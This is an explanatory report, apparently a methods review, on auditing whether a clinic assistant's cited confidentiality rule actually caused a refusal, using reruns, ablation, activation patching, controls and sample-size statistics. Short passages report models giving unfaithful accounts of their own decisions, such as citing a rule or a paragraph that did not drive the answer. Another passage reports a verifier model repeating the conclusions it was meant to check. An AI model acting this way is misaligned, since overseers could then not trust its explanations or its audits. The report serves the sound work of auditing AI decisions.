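A random direction is a weak control for this problem. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, propose a harder one, which is to build a second direction in exactly the same way for a competing principle. They compared Kantian ethics, which judges an act by the rule it follows, with utilitarianism, which judges it by the welfare it produces. For each, they computed the difference between the model's hidden states when told to apply that theory and when simply asked for a decision with reasons. A second model scored every answer for how well it applied each theory, from 0 to 1. The test is then

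specificity = Kantian score with the Kantian direction − Kantian score with the utilitarian direction,

averaged with the same comparison for utilitarianism.

Telling the three models which theory to apply moved the two scores apart by 0.75 to 1 point. Steering hardly separated them, and the true specificity was very probably below 0.06. Many pairs of steered answers were identical word for word, even though the steering directions were meant to represent opposing theories.

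This happened because the two directions were mostly the same. Xu and Sun write the Kantian direction as *s* + *d* and the utilitarian one as *s* − *d*, where *s* is what they share and *d* is what separates them. *d* made up only 5 to 8 per cent of each direction's squared length. *s* mostly resembled an instruction to apply some ethical theory, without specifying which. When they steered along *d* alone, and more strongly, they recovered between a quarter and two-fifths of the effect of the written instructions before the answers deteriorated.

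The method can work, since directions for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone did move answers in opposite ways. However, the main experiment covered only eight situations, plus 24 more for one set-up, and the two models that scored the answers agreed only weakly on the Kantian scores.

Xu and Sun name *Rule vs. Consequence* as work that lacks this control, and the clinic's direction could easily have the same fault. The 200 covered messages differ from the other 200 in more than confidentiality. More of them probably come from strangers, concern sensitive matters or deserve a refusal, and the direction would include those differences too. The engineers should build a competing direction for another rule that leads to refusals, such as the rule against answering people whose identity staff have not verified.

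Attention heads show a similar overlap. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) uses pairs of short phrases that differ by a word or so. In one moral pair, someone either comforts or mocks a crying child. In a pair about prudence, someone either inspects or forgets the tent before a camping trip. Other pairs concern manners, taste or the use of evidence. Five people who did not know the purpose of the study checked which standard each pair involved.

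For each pair, the researchers copied the output of one head at a time from the better version to the worse one and recorded how much the model's verdict moved. If *e* is the effect of a head, then

share of a head = |*e*| / sum of |*e*| over all heads.

The researchers had already used other phrases to pick the ten heads in each of 14 models that seemed most specific to morality. Removing these heads reduced the models' preference for acceptable over unacceptable conduct by 37 to 39 per cent on a separate set of everyday scenarios, compared with 1 to 3 per cent for ten random heads. But the heads mattered about as much for prudence and manners as for morality. Their share of the preference on moral pairs was 1.00 times their share on the other pairs when the prompt contained the word "morally", and 0.90 times when it did not.

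The models could still tell the standards apart. When asked which standard a phrase concerned, they agreed with the human raters 81 to 92 per cent of the time. Ablating the direction that carried this distinction weakened moral verdicts by only 2 to 11 per cent in seven of the eight models tested. Most of a model's moral judgment seems to come from mechanisms it uses for any evaluation, with a small contribution specific to morality. The contribution of a single moral rule, such as confidentiality, could be smaller still.

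Liga and colleagues also tested "features", patterns that a second network learns by breaking hidden states into many simpler parts. In one model, 91 features seemed to respond to moral content, but they were mostly detecting the word "morally". Their average activity fell from 0.150 to 0.007 when the researchers replaced "morally" with "typically" at the end of the moral prompts. It rose from 0.001 to 0.096 when they put "morally" at the end of prompts about neutral subjects such as the weather.

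### When the network compensates

Ablating part of a network may have little effect if backup parts take over. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) replaced the output of one attention layer in a model that was completing factual statements, using outputs from 15 other prompts. In some examples, a later attention layer then contributed more to the answer.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for single heads on ordinary text. They compared how much support for the correct next word a head gave directly with how much support the whole model lost without it:

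self-repair = change in the model's support − change in the head's direct support.

For instance, if removing a head takes away 0.5 points of direct support but the model's total falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair in models of many sizes, but it was incomplete and varied widely from one word to the next, and sometimes a model did better without the head. Perhaps 30 per cent of the repair came from a step that rescales the hidden state before the model picks a word, because removing one part makes the others relatively larger.

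Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that most apparent backups were already active before the ablation, working against the ablated component. Suppose one component adds 3 points to the score for refusing and a later component, which responds to the first, subtracts 1. Ablating the first component removes its 3 points, but the later component also stops subtracting its 1 point, so the score falls by only 2. An engineer might mistake this smaller drop for a backup replacing part of the lost effect.

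To test this, Ahmad and colleagues varied the strength of the ablation instead of simply deleting a component. They had four models judge whether statements were true, using pairs of statements that differed only in the fact asserted. If a neuron has the value *a* for one statement and *a*′ for its partner, then setting it to *v* gives a dose of

*λ* = 2(*m* − *v*) / (*a*′ − *a*), where *m* = (*a* + *a*′)/2.

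A dose of 1 leaves the neuron alone, 0 sets it halfway between its two values, and −1 gives it its partner's value. If the later components were backups that switch on once the signal is lost, their contribution should stay flat and then jump. Instead it changed in a straight line with the dose:

contribution = constant + *γλ*.

Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope *γ* clearly different from zero. The slope was negative in 52 of those, meaning the component normally worked against the first one. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the results at two doses in between.

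The formula shows why deleting a neuron can mislead. Suppose a neuron in the clinic's model has the value 5 when the rule forbids disclosure and 3 when it permits it. Deleting the neuron sets its value to zero, which gives a dose of 2(4 − 0)/(3 − 5) = −4, far beyond the dose at its value under the permitting rule. Copying the value from the permitting run gives a dose of −1, and the engineers can be confident that the model produces such values in normal use.

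Ahmad and colleagues' explanation fits their own results well, but it is less clear that it accounts for the earlier ones. They did not repeat McGrath and colleagues' experiment, and they studied true-or-false verdicts at a single word. In GPT-2 Small, where researchers had first described backup heads, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the straight line. They also found that rescaling explained at most 4.5 per cent of the compensation they examined, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate, though they swapped signals instead of replacing them with unrelated ones. Under either explanation, a small drop after an ablation may understate the component's role.

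### Pushing a model too far

Steering has the opposite risk, because a strong enough push will change almost anything. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, steering at *ρ* = 0.2 or less lowered a model's score on a test of general knowledge by at most 2.25 percentage points. At 0.4, one model's score fell by 5.2 points. Shi found that effects stopped growing steadily beyond a certain strength, which suggests that the hidden states no longer resembled those the model normally produces.

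A large push can also move results in one direction by chance. In Xu and Sun's models, random pushes as large as the natural difference between the instructions lowered the utilitarian score more than the Kantian one. A researcher who tested only the Kantian direction could have mistaken this for successful steering. If the clinic's engineers steer the assistant, they should also test it at the same strength on ordinary messages, such as requests for the clinic's address. If it starts refusing those, the steering has probably just damaged it.

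### Controls for a single refusal

Patching and ablation can at least be run on the employer's own message, so their results bear more directly on a single decision than the averages in most of these studies do. Eftekharizadeh notes that each type of evidence for such a claim could have another explanation, so each also needs a control that leaves out the thing under test but keeps everything else as similar as possible.

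| Evidence | Innocent explanation | Control |
|---|---|---|
| A few components account for most of the effect | They matter for any text | Test random components of the same type from the same layers |
| Patching changes the output | Any foreign activations would change it | Patch from a run that differs only in the fact under test |
| Ablating a direction changes the output | The method gives directions that matter whatever data goes in | Shuffle the labels, find a direction in the same way, and ablate that |

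These controls changed Eftekharizadeh's conclusions. In the patching experiment, activations from a run in which the expert had named one option moved the explanation by 0.194, but activations from a run with a different option moved it by 0.189, so almost none of the effect depended on what the expert had said.

In Llama-3.2-3B, ablating the direction for the expert's choice had a small but clear effect on the explanation, larger than that of ablating a similar random direction. But ablating a direction made from shuffled labels reproduced 61 to 76 per cent of the expert-choice effect. Before seeing the results, Eftekharizadeh had set the limit for this share at half, so the effect did not count as specific.

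A fourth model passed on one measure, but the edits along the real direction were three to twelve times larger than those along the control directions, so their size might explain the result. Eftekharizadeh recommends measuring how much each edit changes the hidden state, since removing two directions of equal length can change it by very different amounts. The tests concerned the model's explanation of an answer it had already given. A failed control shows only that the experiment did not establish a link.

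The clinic's engineers could apply the same approach to the refusal. They would run the employer's message 100 times with each edit and check that the edits are about the same size.

| Direction ablated | Refusals in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| None | 99 |
| Confidentiality | 70 |
| Confidentiality, with shuffled labels | 95 |
| Unverified identity | 72 |

Ablating the confidentiality direction prevents 29 refusals. Ablating the shuffled direction prevents only 4, so the method alone can't explain the result. But ablating the direction for unverified identity prevents 27. The engineers have found something the refusals depend on, but they can't yet call it confidentiality, because it may be a general wariness of outsiders. They could next ablate only the part of the confidentiality direction that it doesn't share with the identity direction.

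They should also check where an ablation has its effect. Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich (2026), in *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation*, do this by comparing cases that a rule covers with cases that it doesn't:

selectivity = flip rate where the rule applies − flip rate elsewhere.

In a study of arithmetic, ablating all the influential neurons the researchers found eliminated at least 97.6 per cent of correct answers. For some neurons, they could write a short rule that predicted which answers would change, such as that the result lies between 175 and 200. Intervening on a highly selective confidentiality direction would change refusals about medical records but not other refusals. Moral principles may not correspond to small groups of neurons as neatly as arithmetic patterns do.

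Even a highly selective direction would not show whether the principle came from the system prompt or from training. Patching between the forbidding and permitting versions helps, because only the written rule differs between them. But a patch at one token could miss most of the rule's influence. Xu and Sun copied the hidden states of the prompt's last token at every layer from a run with a written instruction. This reproduced the model's first word, but the rest of the answer showed at most a tenth of the instruction's effect. The model apparently uses the instruction again as it writes, and a model that reasons for several sentences before refusing will probably do the same with the clinic's rule.

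### Who can run these tests

All of these tests require the ability to read and change a model's activations. A clinic that uses a commercial model over the internet receives only text. McGrath and colleagues worked at Google DeepMind and studied one of the company's own models. The other researchers used open models, which anyone can download and run. The largest of these had 70 billion parameters, and none is among the most capable models now available.

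The clinic could run an open model on its own computers and test that. It could not test an open model as a substitute for a commercial one, because even models of similar size differ. The same procedure gave different results on each of Eftekharizadeh's four models. Some tools exist only for certain models. Liga and colleagues trained their feature dictionaries for six of their 14 models because of the computing required, and Dasdan and colleagues chose Llama 3.1-8B partly because complete neuron descriptions were available for it.

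Otherwise the clinic has to ask the company that provides the model to run the test. The company would then control choices that can greatly affect the result, such as which layer to edit, how strongly to steer and which competing principle to use as a control. An outside auditor could set these in advance, along with how large an effect would count, and ask for the results of every run.

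## How can the tests be combined into a finding about one decision?

Suppose the employer complains, and an auditor has to decide whether the confidentiality rule produced the refusal. The clinic uses the parallel design, so the assistant refuses if either the rule module or the learned component does. The order of the tests matters because the auditor often needs one result to interpret another. A slight fall in refusals after the auditor switches off the rule means little until the auditor knows how much the refusal rate normally varies and whether another component would have refused anyway.

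1. Write down the claim, the rival explanations and the result each one predicts.
2. Copy the trace of the original decision before anyone changes the system.
3. Run the original message many times, unchanged, to measure the noise between identical runs.
4. Change each of the rule's triggering conditions in turn.
5. Remove the rule, then try a permissive version of it.
6. If refusals barely fall, run the four versions with the rule and the learned component each switched on and off.
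7. Test new cases for which the rule and its rivals require different decisions.
8. If the question is still open, edit the model's written reasoning or, where access allows, its activations.

The trace comes early because it determines how to read the four refusal rates. Tests of the model's internals come last because they are the hardest to run and interpret. Editing inputs is also cheap. Karvonen and colleagues' investigations cost one or two dollars each, and less than a tenth of that when a cheaper model ran them.

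### Deciding in advance

The auditor should test the narrow claim that the confidentiality rule, applied to this message, produced the refusal, and list three rival explanations. If the learned component refuses everyone but the patient, refusals will continue after the rule is removed. If a rule about unverified identity is responsible, refusals will become less frequent once staff verify the employer. If the assistant is reacting to something irrelevant, such as the employer's name, a different name will change the result.

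The list should include facts the assistant never mentions. In one case from *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, a model attributed its answer to a single paragraph, although removing any of the paragraphs changed the answer.

The auditor also has to decide what "barely fall" means. Karvonen and colleagues' limits are a reasonable choice. A change of 50 percentage points or more counts as a real effect, and one of 15 or less counts as little or none. If the change is between 15 and 50 points, the auditor reports its size without putting it in either group.

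*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) shows how to separate exploration from testing. Priest rewrote complaints to US banks in 36 styles, which varied the writer's apparent age, education, wealth and location, and had three AI systems decide what remedy each complaint deserved. Priest used 2,000 complaints to explore whether style affected the remedy, recorded the main hypotheses, and then tested them once on 1,000 new complaints. One weakness, which the paper acknowledges, is that Priest chose the limits for a "small" effect after seeing the results. Eftekharizadeh allowed changes to a test during development, but not after seeing the final data.

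### How many runs?

Suppose the auditor wants to know whether removing the rule has any effect at all, and expects the refusal rate to fall from 0.99 to 0.93. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, give a standard formula for the number of runs needed of each version:

*n* = [1.960 × √(2*m*(1 − *m*)) + 0.842 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates and *m* is their average, 0.96. The number 1.960 sets a two-sided 5 per cent level, which means that if the rule had no effect, the test would wrongly report one 5 per cent of the time. The number 0.842 sets the power at 80 per cent, which is the chance of detecting the fall if it is real. For the clinic,

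*n* = [1.960 × √0.0768 + 0.842 × √0.0750]² / 0.06² = 0.774² / 0.0036 ≈ 166.

So the auditor needs about 166 runs with the rule and 166 without it. Smaller effects take many more runs to detect, such as about 424 of each version for a fall from 0.99 to 0.96.

The clinic's engineers used 100, which gave them only a 58 per cent chance of detecting the fall by the same formula. Their counts of 99 and 93 are borderline. The ordinary test for two proportions gives a *p*-value of 0.03, so chance alone would produce a gap this large about 3 per cent of the time. Fisher's exact test, which *Reduce or not reduce* recommends for comparing two proportions, gives 0.065. An auditor using a stricter test like Fisher's needs more runs. A correction described in *Hypothesis testing and sample size considerations for the test-negative design* raises the figure from 166 to about 198.

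But the auditor may not need to know whether the rule has any effect. To conclude that the rule wasn't needed, the auditor only has to show that the fall is smaller than 15 points, and the engineers' 100 runs already put it between about half a point and 11 points. Priest used the same approach, known as equivalence testing. It gives positive evidence that an effect is small, whereas failing to detect an effect may only mean that the test had too few runs.

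Running many tests also raises the chance of a false alarm. If the auditor makes five independent comparisons at the 5 per cent level and none of the changes has a real effect, the chance of at least one false alarm is 23 per cent. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 per cent among the tests. Each of the five comparisons must then meet a 1 per cent level, which raises the number of runs from 166 to about 248. Sadhu and colleagues applied this correction to ten tests of whether verdicts changed more than chance would predict. Each test had to reach 0.005, and one model's result narrowly missed at 0.006.

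The formula assumes that the runs are independent. The clinic tested 20 messages of each kind five times, but runs of the same message tend to agree, so the 100 runs provided less evidence than 100 independent runs would have. If half of the variation were between messages, they would be equivalent to only about 100 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) = 33 independent runs. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), writing for the US standards agency NIST, recommend statistical models that separate variation between messages from variation between runs of the same message. The problem is smaller for a single message, but the result then applies only to that message.

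### Controls

Neutral rewordings are the control for changes to the facts. As a control for changes to the rule layer, the auditor can switch off an irrelevant rule, such as the one about the vaccine fridge.

Identical reruns are not enough to measure the noise. In Priest's study, GPT-4o-mini gave the same decision on a rerun 97.2 per cent of the time. But two versions of the same complaint written in different styles led to different decisions about money in 2.6 to 6.3 per cent of comparisons, depending on the system. The average gaps between groups of writers were at most half a percentage point, so a system can appear to treat groups about equally on average while its individual decisions depend on wording.

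Each test also needs a positive control, a change that must affect the result if the test works. Priest added a documented bank error and a financial loss to some complaints, which raised GPT-4o-mini's remedy by 1.17 points on a 0-to-2 scale. Across the three systems, changes to important facts had effects 49 to 387 times as large as the largest effect of style, so the small effects of style did not mean that the systems ignored what they read.

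The clinic already has a positive control for edits to the message, since a request for opening hours lowered the refusal rate to 0.02, but it needs another for removing rules. The engineers could add an arbitrary rule that no model would have learned, such as "refuse any question about parking", and check that the refusals appear with the rule and disappear without it. If they don't disappear, the engineers have not removed the rule, and they couldn't conclude anything from an unchanged refusal rate for the employer's message.

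Someone should also check the edits. Priest used two outside models to look for edits that changed an important fact. One flagged 3.3 per cent and the other 11.7 per cent, and they rarely agreed on which ones. For a single decision, the auditor can read every edit personally.

Sorting the replies can also introduce errors. For example, a reply that withholds the diagnosis but advises the employer to "plan for a long absence" is arguably a disclosure. If a language model sorts the replies, its mistakes can look like an effect of the rule. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) found that tests on such labels produce too many false positives, and that for many measures the risk is highest when the model agrees with people almost perfectly. Arawjo proposes estimating the model's bias from a smaller set of human labels. With only a few hundred replies,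 it is easier to have a person label them all, without telling that person which version produced each one.

An auditor who uses a language model to judge the case as a whole should not show it the assistant's citation. *Audit Without Verification* (2026) tested models that checked the work of other AI agents, and found that GPT-4.1 Mini mostly repeated the conclusions it was supposed to check. When the researchers deleted only the clause containing the agents' conclusion, the model's accuracy rose from 4.1 to 45.2 per cent on cases the agents had got wrong and fell from 70.5 to 55.7 per cent on cases they had got right.

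### From results to a finding

The table matches patterns of results to findings about the cited rule. "Rule only" means the engineers have switched off the other parts that might refuse.

| Finding | Refusals without the rule | Refusals with the rule only | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule made the difference | Fall sharply | Usually high | In the trace, only the rule module refused |
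| The rule was enough but not needed | Barely fall | High | In the trace, the rule module and another part both refused |
| The rule was preempted | Barely fall | High | In the trace, another part refused before the rule could act |
| The rule was idle | Barely fall | Low | The rule didn't call for a refusal, or nothing used its verdict |
| The rule as cited is misstated | Fall sharply | High | Refusals continue when a cited condition no longer holds |
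| Undetermined | Unclear | Unclear | A control failed, the trace is missing, or the results conflict |

If the assistant refuses even when the patient has consented, it may be misstating its rule, or the rule may have no effect on the decision. To find out which, the auditor removes the rule. Suppose a programmer had left the consent clause out of the clinic's rule module. The module would then refuse every third party, and the refusals would stop when the engineers switched it off. The module's rule would be causing the refusals, but it would differ from the rule the assistant cites. If the refusals continued with the module switched off, something else would be causing them.

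Showing that a rule caused a decision doesn't show that the decision was right. In *Policy-as-Skill* (2026), switching on a controller that applied fixed rules changed 401 of a system's 600 decisions. It corrected 181 wrong decisions but made 137 right ones wrong, for a net gain of only 44. Comparing accuracy alone would therefore greatly underestimate the controller's influence.

"Undetermined" should be a common finding, because a failed control doesn't show that the rule had no effect. A missing trace also shouldn't count in the clinic's favour.

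These are the clinic's results:

| Test | Result | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Trace of the refusal | Both parts refused | Neither part preempted the other |
| Identical runs | 0.99 refused | The decision is stable |
| Consent added to the file | 0.90, against 0.98 for a neutral rewording | Consent matters much less than the rule implies |
| Rule module off | 0.93 | The rule wasn't needed |
| Learned component off | 0.90, against 0.02 with both parts off | The rule was enough by itself |
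| Diverging cases | Only "nobody but the patient" fits them all | The cited rule doesn't describe the assistant's overall policy |

One step remains, which is to confirm that the refusals with consent on file come from the learned component. The engineers put the consent form in the file and switch off the rule module. The assistant refuses 89 times in 100, compared with 90 when the module is on. The traces agree, since the module nearly always found the consent form and permitted disclosure. The auditor can now write the finding:

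"The confidentiality rule was enough to produce the refusal to the employer, but it was not needed, because the assistant's learned judgment also led it to refuse. When a patient has consented, the assistant still usually refuses, and those refusals do not come from the rule."

The auditor doesn't have to look inside the model, because the clinic can switch off each part separately. The internal tests would be worth trying if the rules were in the system prompt, where the engineers can't separate them from the model's learned tendencies.

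### What an outsider can test

| Access | Tests it allows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Sending messages and reading replies | Identical runs, changed facts, diverging cases | Whether the written rule had any effect |
| Editing the system prompt | Also deleting, rewording or reversing the rules in it | Whether the rule would be enough without the model's learned tendencies |
| The rule module and its traces | Also the four versions and the order of operation | What the learned component responded to |
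| The model's weights | Also patching and ablation | Whether the pattern found is specific to the cited principle |

Someone who can only send messages to the assistant can show that a cited rule is a poor guide to its decisions, but can't tell whether the written rule made the difference, was enough but not needed, or had no effect.

Outsiders are also limited in the tests they can run. The employer can't put a consent form in a patient's file, and a clinic might reasonably block someone who sent the same request 166 times. A regulator could arrange for the clinic to register test patients with invented records, and could then send messages about them from several addresses.

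An outsider can also ask the system what would change its decision, then make that change. In *Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems* (2026), a model classified industrial network traffic, quoted the evidence for its decision, and proposed one small edit that should reverse it. The researchers checked the decision again after making the edit, after removing the quoted evidence, and after keeping only that evidence.

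### What the operator must keep

Later reruns are only possible if the clinic keeps enough information to recreate the decision:

- the message, file and rules exactly as each part received them, including where the software cut them short;
- the versions of the language model, system prompt and rules, with any priorities among the rules;
- the settings that control randomness;
- the facts passed to the rule module, each part's verdict, the order in which the parts ran, and any part that didn't run;
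- the reply, the cited rule, and any reasoning written before the decision.

The clinic should keep the text that the model received, not only the document it came from. Sadhu and colleagues' prompt cut off long rules, so an auditor with only the original rules would have wrongly assumed that the model received them in full.

Rombach and colleagues list three questions an auditor will ask about an automated step: why it ran at that point, what evidence the model used, and whether the formal limits held. They recommend marking which parts of a record the system's structure guarantees and which are reconstructions, because the model's account of its evidence is less reliable than the process records.

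Recording a commercial model's version number may not be enough. Żatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, warns that providers can change how they run a model, for example by altering its safety layers, without changing that number. An auditor should therefore alternate between versions of a test, instead of finishing one before starting the next, so that any change affects them equally. The clinic could also run a fixed set of messages every month to check for shifts in the refusal rate.

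If the employer complains a year later and the original message no longer produces refusals 99 times in 100, the auditor is rerunning a different system. The auditor would then have to rely on what the clinic recorded at the time. If the clinic never recorded the learned component's verdict and the provider has withdrawn the model, no one can recover that verdict.
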